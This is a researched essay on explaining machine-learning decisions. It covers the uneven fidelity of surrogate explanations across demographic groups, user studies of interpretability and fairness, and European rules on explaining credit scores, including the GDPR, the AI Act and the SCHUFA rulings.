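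In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network and a simpler model, a logistic regression, on each of four datasets, which covered incomes, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then built two kinds of general surrogate: a small decision tree and a model that adds up one curve per variable. For every surrogate, they compared fidelity between men and women or between racial groups.

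The largest gaps were in the bar exam data. When the surrogates imitated the neural network, fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 13.5 percentage points below average with the curves and 11.5 with the tree. On the other three datasets, no general surrogate fell more than 1.5 points below average for any group. The size of the gap also depended on the measure. For one tree built from the intensive care data, fidelity differed by 1.2 points between men and women, but a measure of how well the tree ranked patients by the original model's predictions differed by 8.1 points.

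The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Giving every group equal weight when training the tree did not reliably reduce the gaps, and in one case widened them considerably. Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a relation that matters to anyone who uses a surrogate to check for discrimination. If a surrogate's error is its output minus the model's, then for any two groups

approval gap in the surrogate − approval gap in the model = average error for the first group − average error for the second

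In the example where few movers have savings, the job rule approves 50% of each group. Its average error is 0 for settled applicants and +30 points for movers, so it shows none of the 30-point gap in the lender's approvals. Overall fidelity would not show this problem, because errors can cancel out in one group and add up in another.

To estimate the practical effect, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations of differing quality. They calculated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. The figure depends on assumptions about human behaviour taken from a different task, and they call for studies with real users.

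Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later looked for causes in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, testing LIME on simulated data in which they controlled how two groups differed. Having few training records from one group produced a fidelity gap of at most 1.6 points. Leaving part of one group's range of values out of the training data produced a gap of up to 4.5 points. By far the largest gap, 27.6 points, arose when the same variable affected the outcome differently in the two groups. This resembles the case of settled applicants and movers in the loan model. On real census data, the gap between men and women was still about 5 to 8 points when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Collecting more records from a minority will therefore not always give its members better explanations.

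*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared six methods that score the inputs behind single predictions, including SHAP and LIME. Depending on the method, explanation quality differed significantly and sizeably by gender in 49% to 60% of the combinations of model, dataset and quality measure. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined the newer practice of using a language model to turn SHAP scores into prose. The prose was less faithful for some groups because certain values, more common in those groups, prompted plausible but false statements. When the language model was also given a person's group, it produced less explanation for some historically disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively.

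These results confirm that average fidelity can mislead, but they only partly answer the question from 2017. The studies group people by characteristics such as sex and race. Someone with an unusual case could belong to any of those groups, and none of the studies measured fidelity among people who had asked for an explanation. A lender could start measuring this by recording how often its published summary gives the wrong result for applicants who complain.

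### Choosing what to leave out

Whoever writes an incomplete explanation must decide what to include. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that this choice gives the decision-maker a great deal of power, which it may use for the applicant's benefit or its own. The paper discusses reasons for single decisions, which American lenders have to give when they refuse credit. A lender typically gives no more than four, and the rules forbid it to omit a factor that was a principal reason.

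The rules do not define "principal", however, and the official guidance accepts more than one way to choose the factors. A lender may choose those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who were only just approved, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for employment and 20 for savings. If people who were only just approved average 25 and 30, the first method makes employment the main reason. If all applicants average 22 and 40, the second makes it savings. The lender can defend either answer, and an applicant who is told only one may work on improving the wrong factor.

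General explanations give the publisher even more discretion. The original lender could publish either the job rule or the savings rule and truthfully report a fidelity of 75%. For moving house, it could report a first-order index of 0 or a total index of 0.5. A publisher can also make a summary look harmless when the model is not. Outsiders can check these choices only if they have access to the model or to a good sample of its decisions.

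Publishing more would reduce this power, but Barocas and colleagues note that enough explanations of single decisions would eventually reveal the model, and firms that want to protect it are unlikely to publish that many. Some published explanations are therefore incomplete because firms want to protect their models, even though people could read more. The original lender's whole model fits in a table of eight rows, so if it published three importance scores instead, it would be doing so to keep the table private.

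## Experiments on what people learn from general explanations

Edwards and Veale preferred subject-centric explanations partly because, they wrote, interfaces with such explanations appeared "far more effective" in experimental tests than those with model-centric ones at helping users complete tasks. Their only source was a study then thirty years old, Berry and Broadbent's *Explanation and verbalisation in a computer assisted search task* (1987). According to Edwards and Veale, both kinds of explanation in the experiment contained the same amount of information, so people could not do better with one merely because they had received more.

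Even so, the article can't support a general preference for subject-centric explanations. Someone searching with a computer's help is using it as a tool and wants to finish the search. A refused loan applicant isn't using the lender's model, and may want to know whether its rule is fair or how to dispute it. Edwards and Veale also introduced their two categories only in 2017 and applied them to an older experiment. One search task is a good reason to test subject-centric explanations on people who face a decision, but it isn't enough to assume they would work better there.

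### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the most complete general explanation, the model's own formula. They ran four experiments with 3,800 lay people in the United States and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model that multiplied each variable by a fixed weight and added the results.

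Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In each group, half had a model with two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and half had one with eight. The two models were almost equally accurate and, with one exception, gave the same predictions for the apartments in the experiment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. Another group had no model.

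After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

error in predicting the model = |model's prediction − participant's guess of it|

departure from the model = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate|

People who saw the two-variable formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output. People who saw the eight-variable formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula and had only the practice apartments. An exact explanation with eight weights was apparently harder to use than a handful of examples. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments that measured it.

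Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants with the two-variable formula deviated from its predictions as much as those with the eight-variable black box did. Every group would have been more accurate if it had copied the model's predictions.

The researchers also included apartments that the model got badly wrong. Its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms alone raised the prediction by $700,000. Participants who could see the formula could have noticed this, yet in the first two experiments their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who could not see it.

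| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on estimates for the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | closer to the model's mistake |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth, nearer the US median | closer to the model's mistake |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | no guessing of the model's prediction | closer to the model's mistake |
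| 4, with a warning | 403 | a message that the apartment was unusual | no significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered whether guessing the model's price had pulled people's own estimates upwards, since those who could predict the model well had just written down a guess close to its inflated price. The harm remained when they removed the guessing step in the fourth experiment, so guessing cannot fully explain it. The warning improved estimates whether or not people could see the formula, which fits the idea that people had overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

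The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the two-variable formula and the eight-variable black box, even when the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a human expert.

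A general explanation did prove useful in this work, though the researchers did not set out to test this. They found the apartments that the model would get wrong by reading its formula, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for inputs that a model handles badly, as an auditor does, while the participants dealt with one case after another, as an official does. A general explanation may well be more useful to auditors than to officials, but a proper test would need auditors as participants.

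The model was also easy to explain because it had no interactions, so the experiments do not show whether people could follow a rule like the three-variable lender's, in which a job matters only to applicants who have not moved. Participants saw the real formula, so any trouble they had with it did not include the errors that a surrogate or an importance score would add.

### Judging whether a decision is fair

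*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek, Veale and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to find out how explanations affect people's sense of justice. Participants read fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, frozen a bank account, or removed a passenger from an overbooked flight. Each case came with one of four explanations: the influence of each variable, the changes that would have reversed the outcome, the most similar past case, or statistics on people of the same age, gender, income or occupation. Participants then rated statements such as "The decision-making process was fair".

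In an online experiment, 325 people in Britain each saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. The style made little difference, though it significantly affected ratings of whether the decision used appropriate factors and, for loans only, whether the process was fair. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refusal. They rated the styles differently, and gave the lowest ratings to explanations based on a similar past case. The larger experiment is closer to most people's situation, because somebody who applies to one lender gets one explanation.

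Nineteen people also discussed the cases aloud in a laboratory. One, looking at a list of influences, could not see why existing debts counted for minus seven. Another understood every point in an explanation but not how the points fitted into "the big picture", which a list with one number per variable does not show.

The four explanation styles do not divide neatly into general and individual ones, and none was generated from a real model. Binns and colleagues asked people whether they understood the process but did not test whether they did. People who said they understood it also tended to call it fair (a correlation of 0.40). Understanding may make people more accepting, or people who accept a decision may be quicker to say they understand it.

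Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, turned the same four styles into explanations of a real model and compared general with individual ones directly. The model predicted reoffending from the Broward County records and used race as a variable. The 160 participants were American crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each saw one style:

- *influence* (general): a row of plus or minus signs for the weight of each variable;
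- *demographic* (general): for each category, such as an age group, the percentage of past defendants with the predicted outcome;
- *sensitivity* (individual): the changes to this defendant's record that would reverse the prediction;
- *case-based* (individual): the percentage of people with identical records who had the predicted outcome.

The experiment included two kinds of unfairness. Half of the participants judged a model that was trained on the raw records and counted being Black against a defendant, and the other half judged a model trained on corrected data. Each participant rated the fairness of predictions about six defendants from 1 to 7. Two of the six were borderline cases, chosen because changing their race alone would have reversed the raw model's prediction.

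Participants noticed both problems and gave lower ratings to the raw model and to the borderline cases. The drop for borderline cases was larger with individual explanations than with general ones. The evidence for this is moderate, since of the four comparisons between an individual and a general style, only sensitivity against influence was statistically significant, and two others came close. The drop was larger because readers of a sensitivity explanation were told outright that the defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white, and one participant called such a case "racial profiling". Readers of the influence chart had to work out for themselves that the defendant's other facts almost cancelled out, so that his race decided the prediction.

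General explanations, by contrast, further raised fairness ratings among people who already trusted machine learning. Higher ratings are a benefit only if the model is fair, and half of the participants were rating a model with a known racial bias. A lender that wanted people's approval more than their scrutiny might therefore prefer to publish a general explanation.

Dodge and colleagues do not report that general explanations were better at exposing a bias in the whole model, although one might expect this. This may be partly because participants rated one prediction at a time and never the model overall. In written comments, however, people with general explanations were especially likely to examine how the model worked, and one complained of "improper weighing of distant vs recent past". A regulator could investigate this kind of objection to the model's logic.

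An explanation can show that a model uses race, but whether people object also depends on whether they already think using race is unfair. About a third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral variable to use, and they did not rate the raw model as less fair than the corrected one.

### Thinking that one understands

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, who might be expected to read these explanations better than crowd workers. They observed 11 at work and surveyed 197 to find out how data scientists used two tools to uncover common problems in models. One tool was the SHAP software. The other builds models that add up a separate curve for each variable, so its charts show the model itself. According to Jude's (2020) summary, the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Observation and a survey can document this,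 but they can't establish whether the same people would have found more problems without any charts.

Lay people can be overconfident too, including with explanations of single cases. Many systems explain individual predictions and leave users to piece together how the whole model behaves. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people without technical training then have an "illusion of explanatory depth", the belief that one understands something better than one does. The explanations were scores that add up to a prediction, as SHAP's do. Participants rated their understanding lower once they had to demonstrate it.

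This finding weakens the case for relying on subject-centric explanations alone. Suppose the three-variable lender tells a refused applicant who has not moved that a steady job would have led to approval. The applicant might conclude that the lender never considers savings, and tell this to a friend who has just moved and whose application depends only on savings. The explanation was correct, but it left the applicant with a false belief about the model and no reason to doubt it. The finding also casts doubt on any study that measures understanding by asking people whether they understand.

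Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a controlled experiment with the comparison group that the 2020 study lacked. Among 119 machine learning practitioners, those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough, such as one they get early on from a tidy chart.

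Lay people who saw a formula in the apartment experiments seem to have had too much to take in, whereas practitioners with charts stopped looking too soon. Forming their own opinion before seeing the model might help both groups. The harm in the apartment experiments disappeared when people had to do this, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend it for professional use. They also suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them, but they had not tested this.

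XALIGN, a display that shows rules beside importance scores, may also reduce over-trust. But the evidence so far is the opinion of three specialists, and people judge their own understanding poorly. A stronger test would put a known fault in the model and count how many people find it with and without the display.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also rate rules as closer to human reasoning than importance scores, and easier to act on. This is plausible, but they base their rating on the properties of the two methods. Neither the apartment experiments nor the two studies of fairness included extracted rules, so these studies cannot show whether a refused applicant would learn more from a four-leaf tree than from three importance scores.

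### Contesting a decision

The clearest gain from general explanations in these experiments was that lay people got better at predicting the output of a model with two variables. Overturning a refusal takes more than this, because the person must find a fault, connect it to their own case and persuade someone with the power to change the result. None of the experiments since 2018 measured whether people could do this. The people who read Binns and colleagues' stories had lost nothing themselves and could not appeal, and Dodge and colleagues' participants were neither defendants nor judges.

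The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguish evaluations in which real users do real tasks from those in which people do simplified ones. Most of the evidence so far comes from simplified tasks. A more realistic experiment could give participants a real stake, such as a payment that depends on a model's decision, and let them appeal. Some would receive a general explanation, some an individual one, some both and some neither. The researchers would plant errors in some decisions and count justified and unjustified appeals separately, since an explanation that just encouraged everyone to appeal would not have taught them much.

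The group given both kinds of explanation would be particularly interesting because Dodge and colleagues propose that people use general explanations to evaluate a model and individual ones to scrutinise particular cases.

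## Disclosing a model's logic under European law, 1995 to 2026

A refused loan applicant can rarely choose between a general and an individual explanation, and gets only what the lender volunteers or the law requires. Since 1995, European data protection law has entitled people to information about the "logic involved" in automated decisions. For the past decade, lawyers have argued over whether this means how a model works in general or why it produced a particular result.

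A French law of 1978 gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing if somebody used the results against them. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 let people in every member state ask for "knowledge of the logic involved" when an organisation processed their data automatically, at least if a computer alone had made a decision that significantly affected them. The directive did not define "logic". Under its preamble, this right must not harm trade secrets, but firms could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold everything.

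The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, strengthened the phrase to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to give people this information around the time it obtains their data, and Article 15 also lets people ask for it later. The duty covers at least the decisions described in Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

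The timing affects what the information can contain. When a lender collects an application form, its model has not yet assessed the applicant, so the lender can only describe the model in general terms. Article 15 uses the same wording, but a request under it may come after a refusal, when there is also an individual result to explain.

### General functioning or individual reasons

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of a decision about them. Their standard for an adequate explanation was fairly general. They thought it should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out which variables matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes approval less likely. Variable importance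 scores and partial dependence plots are meant to answer such questions.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disputed that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a specific decision, as distinct from an explanation of how a system functions. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. Article 22 requires human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision. The European Parliament had wanted to add an explanation to these safeguards, but the final article left it out. Wachter and colleagues also noted that Article 15 repeats the words of Article 13, which applies before any decision is made, and concluded that both articles require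 only general information about a system.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining how a system works and explaining a particular decision. A typical decision model always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who has a full account of how it works and knows their own data can work out the reasons for their result.

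This is true of the three-variable lender. Someone who has moved recently can see from the lender's table that their savings decided the result. But an applicant who knows only that each variable has an importance score of 25 points can't work out their own result, let alone the reasons for it. General information can serve as an individual explanation only if it is nearly complete, so the distinction between the two matters most for the simplified accounts that firms are likely to provide.

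### Laws that ask for the weights

Some other European laws ask for variable importance almost by name.

| Rule | Who has to explain | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| French administrative code, since 2017 | public bodies, when a person affected by a decision asks | an algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, applied to that person's situation |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5, since 2020 | online marketplaces, in their terms for sellers | the main parameters that determine ranking, and the reasons for their relative importance |
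| Digital Services Act, Article 27, since 2024 | online platforms that recommend content or products, in their terms for users | the most significant criteria for recommendations, and the reasons for their relative importance |

The French rule applies even if a civil servant made the final decision with an algorithm's help. A person can also ask which data the algorithm used, where the data came from, what operations it performed and how far it contributed to the decision. Public bodies need not disclose secrets protected by law, but in 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that they may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if explaining how it works would reveal such secrets. The body must also be able to explain to the person, intelligibly and in detail, how it applied the algorithm to them. This rules out algorithms that revise their own rules without the body's control.

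French universities had more freedom because a special rule exempted the algorithms they used to sort applications made through Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. The Constitutional Council accepted the exemption in 2020 on condition that, once admissions were over, each university publish the criteria it had used and how far it had relied on algorithms. Because the criteria are the same for every applicant, this is a duty to give a model-centric explanation, although it doesn't extend to the weights.

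The two EU regulations cover people who may never have received a decision. For example, a hotel that depends on a booking site wants to know why competitors appear above it, and the site must give every hotel the same information in advance. The site does not have to disclose its algorithm or any details that would help others manipulate the results in ways that harm consumers.

Neither regulation prescribes a way to measure importance, and the choice of measure can determine which parameters count as "main". A platform whose model resembled the three-variable lender's could leave out the recent move because its first-order index is 0, or include it because its total index of 0.5 is as high as the others'. Both regulations also require the *reasons* for the relative importance, which importance scores don't provide. Designers who chose a site's weights can explain why, but if a program learned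 the weights from past clicks, the reason may be only that they predicted clicks best, which would give a hotel little idea how to improve.

### The AI Act and proposed amendments

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee confirm each refusal. However, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

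The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system rather than the one that built it. A bank that bought its model from a supplier may struggle to comply, because many financial firms say they only partly understand the AI they use.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems of this type until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system. A delay to those rules would make it uncertain whether anyone could use the right in the meantime.

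The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR at the same time. The proposal would keep the phrase "logic involved". It would let a firm automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could make it, and let an organisation refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The second change might affect rejected applicants who want an explanation mainly as evidence for a lawsuit. The Commission also proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same ground.

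The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a more direct right against lenders. If a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, they can ask it for a clear explanation, including of the logic involved. As with Article 86, the right applies even if a human took part in the decision.

### SCHUFA's secret weights

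Judges have interpreted these rights mostly in disputes over credit scores. Germany's best-known credit agency, SCHUFA, collects data about people's accounts, loans and unpaid debts. Credit agencies use such data to predict how reliably consumers will pay their bills, as the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) explains, and companies use the predictions to decide whether to grant loans or allow purchases on invoice. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), SCHUFA calculates its scores by matching a person's data against statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past.

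In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled that SCHUFA had to tell a woman which of her data it had stored and used. She had at first failed to get finance for a car because SCHUFA had given out incorrect information about her. SCHUFA could withhold the statistics it relied on, the weights of the individual elements and the composition of the comparison groups, because these were part of its score formula, which was a trade secret. She could therefore check her data for mistakes but could not find out how much a mistake affected her score.

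The commentator Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks blamed SCHUFA when they refused applicants, while SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. If SCHUFA made no decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not apply to it. The bank was subject to those rules but did not know SCHUFA's formula for the probability.

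The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case referred by an administrative court in Wiesbaden (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a company that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. In those cases, SCHUFA itself has to explain the logic.

### "Equal weighting"

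The Court of Justice of the European Union still had to decide what such an explanation should contain, and did so on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told her nothing more. CK challenged the city's decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the EU court for guidance.

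"Equal weighting" can describe two lenders that make different decisions. The variables in the three-variable lender have exactly equal weight, whether measured by shuffling or by total indices. The same is true of the reversed lender, which makes a different decision for half of all applicants.

The information CK received also showed her credit standing as very good, although the assessment behind the phone company's refusal had found the opposite. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed at least the data about her that the agency had processed, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

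The EU court started from the words of Article 15, which differ between languages. The word for "meaningful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions is closer to "useful", while the Spanish and Polish versions put more stress on importance. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and easy to understand. It then looked at the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. Paragraphs 58 to 66 of the judgment set out what follows:

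- The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile.
- A complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse it from explaining.
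- The national court could find it sufficient for the agency to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.
- The right to check whether the data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data themselves.
- If the result of the actual assessment differed from the one that the agency told CK about, the agency has to explain how it reached the actual one.

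The court therefore did not adopt the expert's list. It had good reason to doubt that a formula would help, since people in the apartment experiments struggled to use one with only eight weights. But this is an objection to complex explanations, and a complete explanation can be simple. The lender's four-leaf tree is a complete account of its decisions, and most applicants could read it.

Telling people how different data would have changed their result amounts to sensitivity analysis around a single case. For the applicant with a job, no savings and a recent move, the lender could provide this:

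| Change to the application | Result |
|---|---|
| none | refuse |
| no steady job | refuse |
| savings | approve |
| no recent move | approve |

The applicant learns that the job was irrelevant and that savings would have been enough, but not that the job would matter if they had not moved, or how the lender treats anyone else. Real credit data include amounts and dates, so an agency would also have to choose which changes to show and how large to make them, and it could choose ones that make the model look reasonable. The court called this kind of information one possible way to comply.

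The judgment largely settled the academic dispute about Article 15. The court recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism functions and its result for the person. This is close to Selbst and Powles's position, because the court derived the content of the right from what people need to contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues' argument from the preamble did not prevail, because the court used recital 71 to interpret the binding article.

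Surrogates and general importance scores may also not meet the "actually applied" standard, though the court did not discuss either. A surrogate's rule may differ from what the model did with a particular applicant's data, and a general importance score describes a whole population rather than one applicant.

The court also limited the use of trade secrets to refuse access. An Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret. The court held that no country may decide the matter in advance. An agency that wants to keep something secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. This also helps applicants, who often can't tell whether an explanation is true, because the authority can compare the protected details with what the agency told them.

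The administrative court in Wiesbaden applied these principles to SCHUFA on 19 December 2025. According to the court's announcement, relayed by the regional chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, SCHUFA's explanation was inadequate because abstract or general information does not satisfy the GDPR. SCHUFA had to explain individually how it had created the claimant's credit profile, and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse had to take action against SCHUFA. On this view, a model-centric explanation can be part of the answer to an access request, but a standard text that SCHUFA sends to everybody is not enough.

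### The German judgments of October 2026

The civil courts were slower to change. Three weeks before the BGH's next ruling, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that most of them were defending their old positions with new arguments. One obstacle was proof. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), the Munich appeal court (OLG München) took the view that a person who wanted to stop SCHUFA from scoring them had to show specifically that a company's decision about them had rested at least largely on the score, which normally only the company knows.

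The BGH decided four cases on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25), and Rijo reports that their legal reasoning is almost identical. Pfitzer (2026) describes the leading case in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed on to companies in the previous year. Each score came with a probability that he would meet his obligations and with ratings from "++" to "–" for several types of data. For repeated enquiries by the same bank, the probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

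He asked how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. A regional court rejected the request, but the appeal court in Dresden partly agreed with him. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain how informative the score was, but did not require it to reveal the algorithm. SCHUFA then appealed to the BGH.

The BGH held that if a score counts as an automated decision, a letter like this falls short. SCHUFA groups its data into types, which Rijo lists as general data such as date of birth and gender, past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year, credit use, the length of the credit history and, in some circumstances, address data. If x₁ to x₆ stand for a person's data of each type, the process has two steps:

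rating of type i = rᵢ(xᵢ)

score = F(r₁, r₂, …, r₆)

SCHUFA must explain the criteria it uses for each rating and how it weighs the types of data against each other. In 2014, it could withhold the weights altogether. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores for the same person. Following the EU court, the BGH does not require a complex formula or an account of every step of the calculation. It also rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. SCHUFA can still argue that particular details are secret, but then a court or authority must weigh the interests.

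The duty to explain how SCHUFA weighs the types of data is easy to apply if F is a weighted sum, because each type then has one weight that is the same for everybody. If F contains interactions, "weight" has no single meaning, and SCHUFA could give a figure that is correct by one definition but misleading by another. An explanation of the weights would then have to mention the interactions or be specific to the person.

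### Why SCHUFA won its appeals

SCHUFA won all four appeals because the Dresden court had treated a necessary condition as irrelevant. A person has a right to this explanation only if the score significantly affected them, which means that a company relied heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The BGH also found two parts of the Dresden order too vague to enforce: the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and the score's informative value.

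On proof, however, the BGH sided with consumers. The person only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that, at around the same time, the company or an affiliated firm made a decision against them. The courts will then presume that the decision was largely due to the score, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Hubrig compares a score and a refusal that closely follows it to lightning and thunder, because it is reasonable to assume that the first caused the second. The BGH expressly departed from the stricter standards of six appeal courts, including Munich's. It was also not persuaded by the argument that banks have a legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves, since this duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

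The cases went back to Dresden, where the claimants can reword their requests. For each score, the judges there must establish whether a company received it and then turned the claimant down, and whether SCHUFA can rebut the presumption. They must also clarify the status of the "base score", a general figure that appears in SCHUFA's letters. SCHUFA says it calculates this figure only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to companies. If that is true, the base score cannot have disadvantaged anyone, and SCHUFA need not explain it under this part of the GDPR.

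Austrian courts also link the duty to explain to the rules on automated decisions. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled in a case where a mail-order company had consulted a credit agency about a customer (gesetzefinden.at, 2026). A poor score could lead the company's system to refuse payment by instalments or on invoice. The lower court had taken the view that the agency had a duty to explain only if the rules on automated decisions applied.

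Hubrig objects that the BGH has turned a right to information into a tool for limiting damage, because people who merely want to know how SCHUFA assesses them have no claim until they have lost a loan or a flat. The objection is strongest for general explanations. The criteria and weights of a scoring model are largely the same for everyone, and knowing them is most useful before an application, when a person can still decide whether to open another credit card account. A journalist or consumer organisation that wants to examine the whole system also has no refusal on which to base a claim. Data protection authorities can demand the information they need without a refusal, but they don't have to publish it.

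The BGH saw no right under the GDPR to learn how informative a score is, because questions about the scientific soundness of a scoring model go beyond the right of access. German law may go further. Hubrig notes that a new provision on scoring in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026. Blasek (2025) describes an earlier government draft from February 2024, which lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. It would have let people ask agencies for the weighting of the most influential criteria and the informative value of their scores. The Dresden court's order used much the same wording as this draft.

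### A points table that anyone can add up

By the time the BGH ruled, SCHUFA had begun to replace the scores in dispute. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score based on twelve criteria, including payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address. SCHUFA had previously used more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek. The new score runs from 100 to 999 points, and people can look up the points for each criterion in a public table and add them up themselves. BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* (2026), a repost of the company's news, reports that more than 900,000 new users had registered with SCHUFA and its subsidiary bonify by 20 April. That figure shows interest in the score but doesn't measure whether people understood it.

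The table is a complete model-centric explanation of the score. In symbols,

score = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + … + p₁₂(x₁₂)

where pᵢ(xᵢ) is the number of points for a person's value on criterion i. Because the points simply add up, the table also gives each person the information that the EU court suggested, how far different data would have changed their result. And it is available to people who have not yet suffered a refusal, including journalists and researchers, to whom the BGH's judgments give no such right.

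Hubrig is less impressed and calls the twelve criteria only supposedly transparent. Her concern that the October judgments will outlast the old scores is reasonable, since other agencies may not have published their models and SCHUFA could replace its table with something more complicated. The judgments also still matter to anyone a company turned down because of an old score, particularly as the change to the new score is gradual.

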